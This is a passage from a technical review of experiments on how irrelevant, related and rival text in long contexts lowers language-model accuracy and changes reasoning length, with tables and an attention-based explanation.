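| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.5 | 91.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 77.5 | 0.50 |

The drop ratio is the part of the total loss that occurs in the first 10%:

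drop ratio = [accuracy(0%) − accuracy(10%)] / [accuracy(0%) − accuracy(100%)]

If accuracy fell in a straight line, the ratio would be 0.1. The paper's text gives a ratio of 0.58 for Qwen2.5-7B on this set, but its accuracy tables give 0.63 for that model and 0.58 for Llama-3.1-8B.

With filler at this length, the 16 combinations of model and question set have ratios from 0.22 to 1.02, with a median of 0.67. The lowest ratio is for the largest model, Qwen3-Next-80B, on PopQA. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 94% over the first 10% and then to 80%, so most of the drop came later.

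The ratio is unreliable when the total loss is small. On HotpotQA with random passages, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49% at p = 0, 43.5% at p = 10% and 48% at p = 100%. The total loss was only 1 point, so the resulting ratio of 5.5 is meaningless. Each accuracy comes from 200 questions, so a score near 70% has a margin of error of about 6 points.

In the shortest contexts, some ratios are near or below zero. Llama-3.1-8B scored 89% on Natural Questions with 4,000 tokens of filler and 89.5% when related passages made up 10% of the context. But 10% of a context that short is only about three passages. At 128,000 tokens, 10% is about a hundred passages, or some 30 pages of text, so the "first drop" of related passages is small only as a share of the context.

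### Other evidence on similar distractors

The way search engines rank passages may explain part of the steep start. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave a model a question and one irrelevant passage, and told it to decline if the passage didn't contain an answer. They measured how distracting the passage was by the probability that the model answered anyway. Irrelevant passages near the top of the search results were more distracting than those further down.

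Filling 128,000 tokens with related passages takes about a thousand search results per question. If the hundred used at p = 10% were the highest-ranked, the passages added at higher p would be weaker distractors, and that alone would flatten the curve. Gao and colleagues don't say whether they added passages in rank order.

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, ran a smaller test with 20 passages. The small model Phi-2 gave exactly the right answer to 52.5% of questions when it saw only the useful passage, and to 24.5% when it also saw 19 related ones. Replacing 15 of the 19 with low-ranked passages of the same length raised accuracy only to 30.5%. This recovered just 6 of the 28 lost points, which is consistent with the first few related passages having caused most of the loss. But the researchers didn't test the useful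 passage with 19 low-ranked ones, so the extra text could also account for much of the remaining loss.

When the same researchers added related passages to Qwen2.5-1.5B's context, its accuracy fell gradually, from 31% with no added passages to 24% with 79. The text also got longer in this test, so the two curves aren't strictly comparable.

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much steeper drop in accuracy. The researchers hid a sentence containing a secret code among 50 others, then replaced some of the 50 with decoys that were identical to it except for the code. Accuracy was 100% with no decoys, 67% with one, 33% with two and 7% with five. However, the decoys are rival statements, and nothing in the text shows which code is right. A reader who found every code and picked one at random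 would be right 50%, 33% and 17% of the time with one, two and five decoys. With only 15 trials per point, the results are compatible with guessing, so they are weak evidence of how irrelevant facts affect accuracy.

Ghaffari and colleagues also compared four grades of distractor in lists of 300 records, all about 20,000 tokens long. One question asked for the castle of Stannis Baratheon, a character in *A Song of Ice and Fire*. These are the accuracies in per cent:

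| The other 299 records | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Notes on unrelated objects | 100 | 100 |
| Different kinds of fact from the same fictional world | 100 | 100 |
| The same sentence about clearly different characters | 88.9 | 96.7 |
| The same sentence about characters with the same surname | 100 | 98.3 |

More similar names did not make the task harder, which suggests that similarity has more than one dimension. But the evidence is thin, because Claude's 88.9% comes from four errors in 36 answers, and over a third of the calls to Claude failed and were excluded.

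Related material also hurt performance more than random material in *UNREAL* (2026), which compared equal numbers of each with the evidence always present. The gap grew with more text. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) reports a strong negative correlation between distractor density and accuracy at a fixed length. This correlation is consistent with either a steady decline in accuracy or a steep early drop.

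### Attention and softmax

Gao and colleagues attribute their curve to how models distribute attention. Before a language model writes a token, many components called attention heads work in parallel, each comparing the current position with all the text so far and giving every earlier token a score. A function called softmax then turns each head's scores into shares that add up to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The larger a token's share, the more it contributes to the head's output.

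Suppose the evidence has an attention score of 3 and 20 other items each score 0. Since e³ is about 20 and e⁰ is 1, the evidence gets 20/(20 + 20), or half the attention. With 200 items scoring 0, it gets 9%. An item with a score of 2 takes as much attention as about seven items with a score of 0, because e² is about 7.4. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if scores stay within fixed limits, every item's share shrinks towards zero as the number of items grows.

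To apply this to their test, Gao and colleagues compare each kind of token with the evidence. On average, tokens in the weaker distractors (filler or random) score Δₑ lower than the evidence, those in related passages Δₕ lower, and those in the question and instructions Δₒ lower. A token whose score is lower by Δ counts e^(−Δ) times as much. With T_d distractor tokens and T_o tokens of question and instructions, the attention left on the evidence is

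A(p) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c),

where a = T_d·e^(−Δₑ), b = T_d·e^(−Δₕ) and c = T_o·e^(−Δₒ). The 1 in the denominator stands for the evidence itself, and the other terms stand for everything that competes with it.

Each equal rise in p replaces some weaker distractors with related ones and adds the same amount to the denominator. The first additions reduce attention most because the denominator is still small. Growing from 1 to 2 halves attention, while growing from 10 to 11 lowers it by only 9%. The curve therefore falls steeply and then levels off, which makes it convex. If D is the denominator, the second derivative of A is 2(b − a)²/D³, which is positive whenever a and b differ.

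Convexity alone doesn't make the early fall large, since a convex curve can be almost straight. The steepness depends on the ratio b/a, which equals e^(Δₑ − Δₕ). In Llama-3.1-8B, the measured gap between the two margins averaged 5.83, so b/a is about 340. One token of a related passage therefore competes as strongly as 340 tokens of filler. In a long context, where a is much larger than 1 and c is negligible,

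A(p)/A(0) ≈ 1 / (1 + p(b/a − 1)).

At p = 0.01, the attention is 1/(1 + 3.39), or 23%, of its value at p = 0. At p = 0.1, it is 1/(1 + 33.9), or 3%, of that value.

### What the theory assumes

The formula gives every token of one kind the same score. Real scores vary, and softmax gives most of the weight to the highest ones, so an average can be misleading.

The derivation also treats the useful passage as a single token. For a passage of 125 tokens, a, b and c should each be 125 times smaller. With Δₑ at 8.5, the middle of the measured range of 7 to 10, this lowers a from about 26 to 0.2, so it is no longer much larger than 1. Attention would then fall to about 63% at p = 0.01 and 15% at p = 0.1. Most of the fall would still come early, but the first 1% would reduce attention much less.

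Gao and colleagues measured the margins in two Llama models, using only the few heads that respond most to the useful passage. In the larger model, the gap was 8.0 when 1% of the distractors were related and 4.1 when 90% were. They note that this decrease gives the first related passages an even greater advantage than a constant gap would.

A formula for attention doesn't directly predict accuracy, so the next table compares the formula's predictions with the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions with filler at 128,000 tokens. The last three columns give the percentage of the total loss that has occurred by each value of p. The predictions use the ratio of 340 and the long-context formula.

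| Related share p | Accuracy | Actual loss so far | Loss if accuracy followed attention | Loss if accuracy followed the logarithm of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85.5 | 6 | 77 | 25 |
| 3% | 78.0 | 36 | 91 | 41 |
| 10% | 72.5 | 58 | 97 | 61 |
| 40% | 66.0 | 84 | 100 | 84 |

Attention falls much too fast to match the accuracies, while its logarithm roughly matches them from 3% onwards. This result comes from a single model on a single question set, but a separate experiment supports the same pattern. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, measured attention on the evidence in more than 126,000 trials with five small models. The logarithm of that attention explained 35 to 58% of the variation in how much probability the models lost on the right answer, and for every model it explained more than attention itself did.

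In one of those models, the loss stayed near zero until attention on the evidence fell to about 0.35. A similar threshold could explain why the first 1% of related passages hardly affected Llama-3.1-8B. Liu didn't intervene on attention, so the results show that attention predicts failure but don't establish that it causes failure.

As an intervention, Gao and colleagues divided all the scores by 0.9 before applying softmax. This shifts attention towards the highest-scoring tokens, which should help if those tokens belong to the evidence. Accuracy fell at every value of p. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to work with unsharpened attention, so the change disrupted it. That is plausible, but the theory still lacks a successful causal test.

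### Removing distractors

If a few related passages cause most of the harm, removing only some of many such passages should help little. Filtering also shortens the text, so an improvement could come from having fewer related passages or from the shorter length. Gao and colleagues ran two experiments to separate these effects, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on all four question sets.

In one experiment, they shortened a context of 131,000 tokens in steps of about 20,000, removing only related passages in one condition and only random ones in the other. The two conditions started and ended with opposite mixtures:

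| Total tokens | Related share when removing related passages | Related share when removing random passages |
|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 80% | 20% |
| 89,000 | 71% | 29% |
| 47,000 | 44% | 56% |
| 27,000 | 3% | 97% |

As the token count fell to 47,000, accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both conditions. Removing related passages produced a larger gain only in the last step, which left six or seven of them.

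The other experiment removed both kinds of passage in proportion, so the related share stayed at 20, 50 or 80% while the text shrank to 27,000 tokens. Accuracy rose as the text got shorter, and the three curves largely overlapped. Gao and colleagues conclude that, until almost no related passages are left, filtering helps mainly by shortening the text. They recommend keeping such passages out in the first place, although a search that returns only useful passages is hard to build.

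The overlap fits the main result, because shares between 20 and 80% all lie on the flat part of the curve. The attention formula is harder to reconcile with the condition that removed only random passages. About 26,000 tokens of related text remained at every step, so the whole improvement came from removing random text. If random passages competed as weakly as filler, they would hold only about 1% of the distractors' attention at the start, and removing them should have made almost no difference.

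Random passages may distract models much more than filler does, as the two weakest models' low scores with all-random contexts suggest. Alternatively, length itself may lower scores, though researchers dispute this.

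## Whether longer text or competing content does the damage

If length alone lowered accuracy, a distractor fact would do no more harm than neutral filler of the same length. If competition with the evidence were the cause, neutral filler would do no harm at any length. Researchers have found apparent support for both views, partly because they padded problems with different kinds of text and partly because some of the "competing" text contradicted the evidence.

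### A true-or-false task padded to 3,000 tokens

In *Same Task, More Tokens*, Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) kept each question and its evidence fixed while lengthening the text around them. Each of their 300 base problems requires two facts to solve. For example, the facts might be that Ann is younger than Ben and that Cara is younger than Ann, and the question might be whether Cara is younger than Ben. The researchers used GPT-4 to expand each fact into a paragraph without adding information, and checked the results.

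They then padded the text from about 250 tokens to as many as 3,000, using copies of the two paragraphs, similar paragraphs from other problems of the same type, or text from unrelated books. They left out any similar paragraph that mentioned a person or thing from the problem, so that none could contradict the evidence. The similar paragraphs are therefore distractor facts in the strict sense.

Across five models of the time, average accuracy fell from 92% to 68% when the text reached 3,000 tokens. Guessing would get half the questions right, so the models lost more than half of their advantage over guessing. Some also became more likely to reply that the text didn't contain enough information, which counted as wrong.

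Competition doesn't explain these results well. Accuracy fell for every model even when the padding was only copies of the evidence, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less than they did with irrelevant text. Unrelated book text usually did more damage than similar paragraphs, the opposite of what Levy and colleagues expected. One guess is that the names helped a model pick out the right paragraphs from similar ones, perhaps by matching Ann and Cara, while a remark about someone's age in the middle of a novel looks like part of the story. The models are now old, and 3,000 tokens is short by current standards, so the size of the drops is mainly of historical interest.

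### Models that could recite the evidence

A model might fail on a long text because it can't find the evidence. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to rule this out. They split each problem into evidence and a question, put the evidence at the start and the question at the end, and filled the space between with essays by the programmer Paul Graham. In a separate run, they asked the model to copy the evidence and the question word for word.

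Llama-3.1-8B did this perfectly for 970 of 1,000 items from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, both without padding and with 30,000 tokens of it. But with the padding, its accuracy on the questions fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. Guessing would get 25%.

Du and colleagues then tried padding that should distract less. One version consisted only of whitespace. In another, they hid the padding so that the model couldn't attend to it, but still counted its tokens when numbering the positions of everything else. They also tried putting the whitespace before the evidence, so that the evidence and the question were next to each other. These are Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy drops at 30,000 tokens, in percentage points:

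| Task | Accuracy without padding (%) | Essays | Whitespace | Hidden padding | Whitespace before the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 listed numbers | 96 | 85 | 48 | 50 | 20 |
| GSM8K | 88 | 12 | 7 | 20 | 7 |
| MMLU | 63 | 24 | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 57 | 48 | 32 | 50 | 18 |

The researchers conclude that longer text hurts performance by itself, even when retrieval is perfect and nothing distracts the model. The recitation test doesn't fully establish that retrieval is perfect, because a model that can copy the evidence on request may still fail to consult it when answering. But at least some errors occur after the model has used the evidence. In one printed answer, written after 25,000 tokens of whitespace, the model correctly works out that x2 equals 100 and then writes that it doesn't have the value of x2.

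The models didn't always recite perfectly either. On GSM8K, the share of items that Llama recited exactly fell by 10 points, close to its 12-point drop in accuracy. On MMLU, the share fell by 29 points for Mistral-7B, the other open model in the study. The GSM8K test also involved little multi-step reasoning, because the evidence already included worked steps from the solution.

The last column of the table shows that distance matters for some tasks. Moving the evidence next to the question more than halved the loss on the addition task, but made almost no difference on MMLU.

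Du and colleagues tested larger closed models only with whitespace, and the results were mixed. GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K at 30,000 tokens but only 1 on MMLU. Gemini 2.0's accuracy on GSM8K rose by 6 points. Both models added the numbers perfectly at every length. Claude's accuracy on MMLU fell from 82% to 15%, well below chance, so many of its responses probably didn't contain a valid option.

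Claude's rows for the addition task and HumanEval are identical in the published table. Both start at 90.2% and then fall by 0.6, 5.4 and 4.8 points. The 90.2% baseline fits HumanEval, where it would mean 148 correct answers out of 164, but every other baseline for the addition task is a whole percentage. The addition row is therefore probably a copying error, and Claude's real results on that task are unknown.

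The study also tested a remedy in which the model first copies out the evidence and then solves the problem in a fresh, short prompt. On GSM8K with 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. But the fresh prompt is both shorter and free of essays, so the improvement fits either explanation.

### Hidden padding and whitespace as controls

Hidden padding looks like the ideal control for length, because the model can't read it. Liu tested this by comparing hidden filler with the same filler left visible. Each text contained one statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to give the code. The neutral filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. A further condition used competing statements, which gave codes for randomly chosen nouns in the same words as the evidence. The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B were:

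| Text around the evidence | Length in tokens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral filler, visible | 32,000 | 96–99 |
| The same filler, hidden | 32,000 | 48–54 |
| Competing statements, visible | 8,000–32,000 | 11–21 |

The model lost almost half its accuracy when the filler was hidden, but practically none when the same filler was visible. The likely reason is that the model was not trained on the gaps that hidden filler leaves between visible tokens. A token's position affects how strongly it attends to others, and hidden filler still takes up positions. The question might therefore be at position 32,000 and the evidence at 16,000, with nothing visible in between. During training, the positions between two distant tokens contained readable text.

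Du's table gives another reason for doubt. Llama's GSM8K score fell 20 points with hidden padding and 12 with visible essays. If hiding text only removed distraction, it should never lower scores more than leaving the text visible.

Whitespace isn't a neutral control either. Liu tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on MMLU questions with 4,096 tokens of text. The model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with visible neutral text, 53.9% with hidden filler and 36.0% with visible whitespace. Whitespace had no such effect at 2,048 tokens. Long runs of spaces are presumably rare in training text too, so a model may handle them badly for reasons unrelated to the number of tokens.

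These comparisons weaken Du's case, but they don't refute it. Liu reproduced the MMLU losses with hidden padding in two other models, but had no MMLU results with visible filler beyond 4,096 tokens for comparison. Du's main experiment used essays as ordinary, visible filler, so Llama's 24-point loss on MMLU could come from their length, from the distance between evidence and question, or from something in the essays. No later experiment has separated these causes.

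### Rival statements and irrelevant ones

Most of the accuracy lost with competing statements was due to statements that weren't distractor facts, so the low accuracy is weaker evidence that distractor facts are harmful than it appears. Liu drew the nouns at random from a list of 51, so about one statement in 51 gave the river a different code.

The number of rivals rose with text length, averaging 0.8 at 512 tokens, 3.2 at 2,048 and about 50 at 32,768. Every text of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one rival. With 50 rivals, a reader who noticed every code and picked one at random would be right 2% of the time. The model was right 11 to 21% of the time, which is better, so its low score doesn't show that it reads badly.

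Some of the shorter texts happened to contain no rival, so Liu could separate the effects of the two kinds of statement. Across the five models, accuracy was 97 to 100% without a rival and 25 to 52% with at least one. Converting the published losses for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens back into probabilities shows that, without a rival, the model typically gave the right code 97% as much probability as it had in a short text. This fell to 25% with one rival and 11% with two. Even an ideal reader couldn't justify more than 50% with one rival or 33% with two.

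Statements that shared only the format had almost no effect. Liu also inserted zero to five of them, and their number explained at most 0.3% of the variation in loss. However, most of this evidence comes from very short texts. About 45% of the 512-token texts had no rival, whereas only about 4% of the 2,048-token texts would have had none, given an average of 3.2 rivals per text.

Ghaffari and colleagues found the same contrast with Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. It still found the right code every time when up to 100 surrounding statements gave other codes under labels such as "backup code". When the surrounding statements repeated the evidence with only the number changed, accuracy was between 0 and 7%.

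The best evidence on format-only statements for larger models and longer texts is the 300-record test described in the previous section, in which only Claude Sonnet 4's drop was statistically significant. GPT-4.1 cited the correct record even in its two wrong answers, so it found the evidence but used it incorrectly.

Some of Gao, Chen and Huang's related passages may have been rivals. If one rival can do more harm than 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, a few among the first hundred passages could account for part of the steep early drop in their results. Checking the passages for alternative answers would show how much of the drop rivals explain.

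### Reasoning problems in long neutral text

Looking up a code takes one step, and a model might cope with neutral filler there but not in a longer derivation. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, tested this with ordinary GSM8K problems, without supplying the worked steps. They placed each problem either at the end or in the middle of up to 64,000 tokens of padding. The neutral padding was unrelated encyclopedia and news text. The other two kinds were GSM8K problems with their solutions, and GSM8K problems without them. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with about 64,000 tokens of padding in every column after the first:

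| Model | No padding | Neutral text, problem at end | Neutral text, problem in middle | Solved problems, problem in middle | Unsolved problems, problem in middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92 | 90 | 58 | 0 | 4 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 96 | 86 | 72 | 56 | 34 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 100 | 98 | 100 | 8 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96 | 98 | 96 | 98 | 76 |
| Kimi k2.5 | 92 | 98 | 96 | 92 | 60 |

Adding 64,000 tokens of neutral text made no clear difference for three of the five models, wherever the problem appeared. Qwen2.5-7B lost about 30 points when the problem was in the middle, and a second sample of problems gave nearly the same result. Text unrelated to the task can therefore hurt a small model. Each figure comes from only 50 problems, so differences of several points mean little.

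The much larger losses when the padding was other maths problems aren't evidence about distractor facts, because a model that answered a padding problem may have misjudged which question it was supposed to answer. When the target problem was in the middle, about 76% of wrong answers matched the answer to a padding problem, compared with 22% when it was at the end. At 8,000 tokens, repeating the target problem at the end brought all nine models in the full study to within 4 points of their usual end-position accuracy. Zhang and colleagues didn't test four of the nine, all newer releases, with neutral text.

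Results on harder problems are less reassuring. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) put text from Shakespeare's plays before 400 olympiad-level maths problems. Accuracy fell for all five reasoning models tested. It fell from 73.8% to 64.0% for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and from 82.8% to 80.3% for Gemini 3 Flash, a drop that could be due to chance. The Shakespeare text contains no rival values and no quantities that a model might add to a sum, so competition in Liu's sense is an unlikely cause. The models also wrote shorter reasoning, which the next section discusses.

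These results may differ because the problems differ in difficulty. When Rodionov and colleagues ran 30 of the olympiad problems 50 times each on two of the models, most of the loss was on the medium and hard problems. GSM8K is easy for current models, so a small effect of length would be hard to detect there.

Ghaffari and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 100 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires two facts. They kept each question's two useful paragraphs and eight irrelevant ones, and lengthened the text with paragraphs from a general pool. Accuracy was 66% at 4,000 tokens, 65% at 32,000 and 57% at 512,000. The added paragraphs were mostly unrelated to the question, so length may have started to reduce accuracy somewhere beyond 32,000 tokens, though a difference of eight or nine questions in 100 is modest evidence.

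Most tests in this report that add distractors to multi-step problems use far shorter texts. In GSM-DC, for example, neither length nor contradiction is likely to explain the falling accuracy. But none of the experiments above compared distractors like GSM-DC's with neutral filler of equal length in the same multi-step problem. The closest comparison used Levy's two-fact questions, where the unrelated text usually did more harm.

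## How reasoning models behave when irrelevant material is added

A reasoning model can use its long chain of thought to check whether each stated fact matters, but it can also build a calculation around an irrelevant one. Evaluators can measure the length of the chain as well as accuracy. In the main experiments, some added text made models reason for longer and other text made them stop sooner, and accuracy usually fell in both cases.

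### NoisyBench

*Lost in the Noise* introduced NoisyBench, which adds text to questions from eleven existing test sets. Three sets test question answering from documents (SealQA, MultihopRAG and Musique). Three test reasoning: AIME 2025 (a maths competition), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and BBEH-Mini (a shorter version of BIG-Bench Extra Hard). The other five cover social bias, a model's attitude to itself and tool use.

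Each question appears in four conditions: with nothing added, with random documents, with random chatbot conversations, or with material that resembles the question. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the resembling material for the reasoning tests, while the question-answering sets came with their own. Most additions exceed 12,000 tokens, but those for AIME are noticeably shorter. These are scores for two of the seven models, in per cent:

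| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro, nothing added | Random documents | Random chats | Resembling material | gpt-oss-120b, nothing added | Resembling material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 | 93.0 | 90.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 | 78.2 | 73.2 |
| BBEH-Mini | 70.2 | 66.3 | 58.5 | 35.2 | 53.0 | 33.6 |
| SealQA | 65.6 | 65.1 | 64.8 | 64.0 | 60.4 | 37.6 |
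| MultihopRAG | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 | 77.0 | 72.4 |
| Musique | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 | 85.0 | 64.3 |

When the added material resembled the problem, Gemini lost 35 points on BBEH-Mini but only 4.5 on AIME, which is little more than one of the test's 30 problems. Distraction can still greatly reduce scores in competition maths, as DeepSeek-R1 fell from 76.0% to 41.4% on the same AIME test. Gemini's smaller loss on AIME may partly reflect the shorter additions used there.

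The headline figure of "up to 80%" partly reflects the researchers' use of a harmonic mean to average the eleven scores. This mean divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, so a single score near zero pulls the whole average down. The largest published fall, 80.6%, was for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and depends heavily on one tool-use score that went from 10.2% to 0.8%. The arithmetic mean of the same eleven scores falls by 45%.

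The seven models' mean scores across the six question-answering and reasoning tests fell by 5 to 14 points with random documents added, 5 to 12 with random chats, and 13 to 27 with similar but irrelevant material.

The scoring rule may understate how much irrelevant material lowers accuracy. NoisyBench scores these tests by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right, and uses k = 8 when the original test doesn't specify a value. If a model's chance of a right answer fell from 60% to 30%, pass@8 would fall only from 99.9% to 94%. It is unclear how often k was actually 8, because gpt-oss-120b's GPQA score without distractors, 78.2%, is almost the same as the 78.3% that Rodionov and colleagues got from single answers.

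### What the resembling material contains

The instructions for writing the resembling material don't require it to be true. A language model then checked each addition twice. The second check was meant to confirm that the text neither contains nor implies the right answer, but its prompt calls the addition an "incorrect option" and requires it to be "factually false". That requirement suits a wrong choice in a multiple-choice question. Applied to a document, it could reject true but irrelevant text and pass false text. Together, the two checks removed 2.7% of the items.

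Some of the added material bears on the question. One printed example asks who holds the record for the most Grammy wins for album of the year. The added text includes a comment that Taylor Swift has the most, with four, and a passage that credits the engineer Serban Ghenea with five. Both are relevant whichever answer the benchmark expects. Another example, from the social-bias set, asks who strictly obeys their husband. Judging from the model's chain of thought, the added text includes a story in which one of the two people listens to her husband and accepts his view. The expected answer is that nobody can tell, so a model that picks her because of the story is marked wrong.

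Rival statements may account for much of Gemini's fall from 84.0% to 33.0% on MultihopRAG. The random documents are better evidence about distractor facts, and their effect is smaller.

### Longer reasoning and lower accuracy

The NoisyBench researchers also sorted the questions into five groups by how similar the added text was to the question. In the groups with more similar text, models reasoned for longer and got fewer answers right. Adding longer text did not make the reasoning longer. The researchers conclude that the extra reasoning went into examining text that looked useful.

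The groups pool all three kinds of addition, so the most similar groups probably contain most of the false or rival material. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) kept the number of distractors constant and varied only how closely they resembled the target problem. They tested five older open-weight models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. Each distractor was a complete small problem, and the prompt repeated which question to answer. Similar distractors lowered accuracy in maths, where they suggested a different operation, and especially in analogies, where they suggested a different rule. They did not lower accuracy in chains of linked statements, because the names in the question identified the right chain.

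In the maths task, average accuracy was 89.5% with each problem's statements in order and 76.3% with the statements shuffled within each problem. When Gupta and colleagues shuffled statements across problems, so that the target was mixed in with the distractors, accuracy fell to 55.1%. The prompt contained the same statements in all three versions, so how much irrelevant material lowers accuracy evidently depends a great deal on how easily a model can tell it apart from the rest.

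These findings don't establish whether longer reasoning causes errors. A longer chain gives a model more chances to follow a false lead, but a hard question could produce both the long chain and the wrong answer. To limit the effect of question difficulty, the NoisyBench researchers generated five answers to each question and ranked them by length. Each question contributes one answer to every rank, so differences between questions can't explain differences in accuracy between ranks. When similar but irrelevant material was added, longer answers were less accurate on every test they reported. With nothing added, longer answers were also less accurate on BBEH-Mini but more accurate on Musique.

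Ranking still leaves differences between attempts at the same question. An attempt that runs into a contradiction gets longer because it is going wrong, so the extra length may not have caused the error. Gema and colleagues also controlled how much reasoning they asked for, which makes it easier to tell whether longer reasoning causes errors or results from them.

The researchers' counting tasks start with a sentence such as "You have an apple and an orange" and end by asking how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. Between the two sentences are one to five distractors, which are either numerical statements, such as ones about probabilities, or snippets of Python code. In the natural condition, the researchers didn't specify how much to reason and ranked five answers by length. In the controlled condition, they asked for a set amount of reasoning, with instructions that ranged from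 "don't think" to "ultrathink".

With numerical distractors, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with little reasoning to 85–90% with the most, in both conditions. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy with five distractors dropped from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest, but only in the natural condition. R1's long answers were therefore probably long because the reasoning had already gone wrong. Asking Opus 4 for more reasoning lowered its accuracy, although a word like "ultrathink" may itself imply that the question is harder than it looks. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable, and with the Python snippets it rose as the researchers allowed more reasoning.

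Gema and colleagues read the models' reasoning chains and found that the models often considered the simple answer, then went back to the distractors, trying to use everything in the prompt. This fits the idea from the zebra puzzles that models have learned to treat every clue as relevant.

Adding distractors raised accuracy in a variant where the researchers worded trivial questions like famous paradoxes. One question mentions a room of people and the chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models recognised the paradox and tried to solve it. More distractors made the wording less recognisable, and o3 in particular did better.

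Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to find cases where longer reasoning lowers accuracy, so the results show that this can happen but give little evidence of how often it does. On ordinary school maths and on GSM-IC, the test that adds one irrelevant sentence to each problem, accuracy stayed high as reasoning got longer.

### Added text that shortens reasoning

Rodionov and colleagues found the opposite change in length. These are their results for the olympiad problems, clean and with 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays in front:

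| Model | Accuracy, clean (%) | Accuracy, with plays (%) | Drop (points) | Reasoning tokens, clean | Reasoning tokens, with plays | Cut in reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 9.8 | 24,180 | 11,876 | 51 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 6.7 | 28,771 | 16,415 | 43 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 5.7 | 9,240 | 6,252 | 32 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 4.0 | 29,615 | 23,380 | 21 |
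| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8 | 80.3 | 2.5 | 23,090 | 19,879 | 14 |

The models whose reasoning shortened most also lost the most accuracy. On MATH-500, an easier set of competition problems, even a few hundred tokens of unrelated text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer additions shortened it by 50%.

The irrelevant text shortened the reasoning mainly by reducing how much the model checked its answers. On MATH-500, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer about 12% sooner with the plays added, but the part of the reasoning chain after that answer shrank by 36%. The researchers also took nearly finished chains, deleted the last 64 tokens and let the model continue. Within the next 64 tokens, 21% of the chains ended when there was no added text, compared with 46% when there were 16,000 tokens of it. The model was more likely to write "wait" or "alternatively" without the added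 text.

If the errors came from less checking, making the models check more should recover the lost accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues took the reasoning chains written with the plays in the prompt and appended an instruction to check everything again. Gemma's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays still in the prompt and to 71.8% with them removed, close to its clean score of 72.7%. Qwen3.5-27B reached only 68.5% with the plays and 69.3% without them, against a clean score of 74.5%. The same instruction worked better without the plays, so the amount of checking can't be the whole explanation.

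Researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on problems with irrelevant text added. Before this training, adding 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation shortened its reasoning on MATH-500 by 40% and lowered its accuracy from 94.5% to 89.1%. After the training, the reasoning shrank by only 9%, but accuracy still fell from 96.1% to 89.8%. The training restored most of the lost reasoning length but barely changed the model's accuracy when the irrelevant text was present.

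### Why the two results can both hold

The two studies added different kinds of irrelevant material. Rodionov and colleagues chose Shakespeare's plays because they are plainly irrelevant, and their prompt labelled them "old data". Qwen3-32B mentions the plays only briefly in its reasoning chains and dismisses them. A passage written to resemble the question uses more tokens because a model has to examine it before setting it aside.

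Irrelevant text doesn't lengthen reasoning just because it shares the question's subject. When Rodionov and colleagues replaced Shakespeare's plays with proved results from olympiad maths, gpt-oss-120b scored 63.5% and used about 11,000 tokens, almost the same as with the plays. The text presumably has to look like part of the particular question to lengthen reasoning.

Two results for gpt-oss-120b on GPQA-Diamond still disagree. When the plays were added, its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6% and its reasoning became about two thirds shorter. In NoisyBench, adding random documents to the same questions lowered its accuracy only from 78.2% to 75.3%. The plays were probably several times as long as the documents, which may explain the difference, but nobody has tested this directly.

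Reasoning length alone is a poor measure of distraction, because a short chain of reasoning can mean either that the model ignored the irrelevant text or that it skipped a necessary check. Evaluators need to look at both the model's accuracy and the reasoning itself to tell which happened.

### Whether reasoning protects a model

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, compared models that reason by default with models that don't. The test has 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with and without a red herring, here a passage with a median length of 37 words. The problems have a median of 226 words, so length is an unlikely cause of any large drop. Each of 38 models answered every version five times. Overall, the red herring cost 12.3 points:

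| Type of model | Number of models | Clean (%) | With red herring (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
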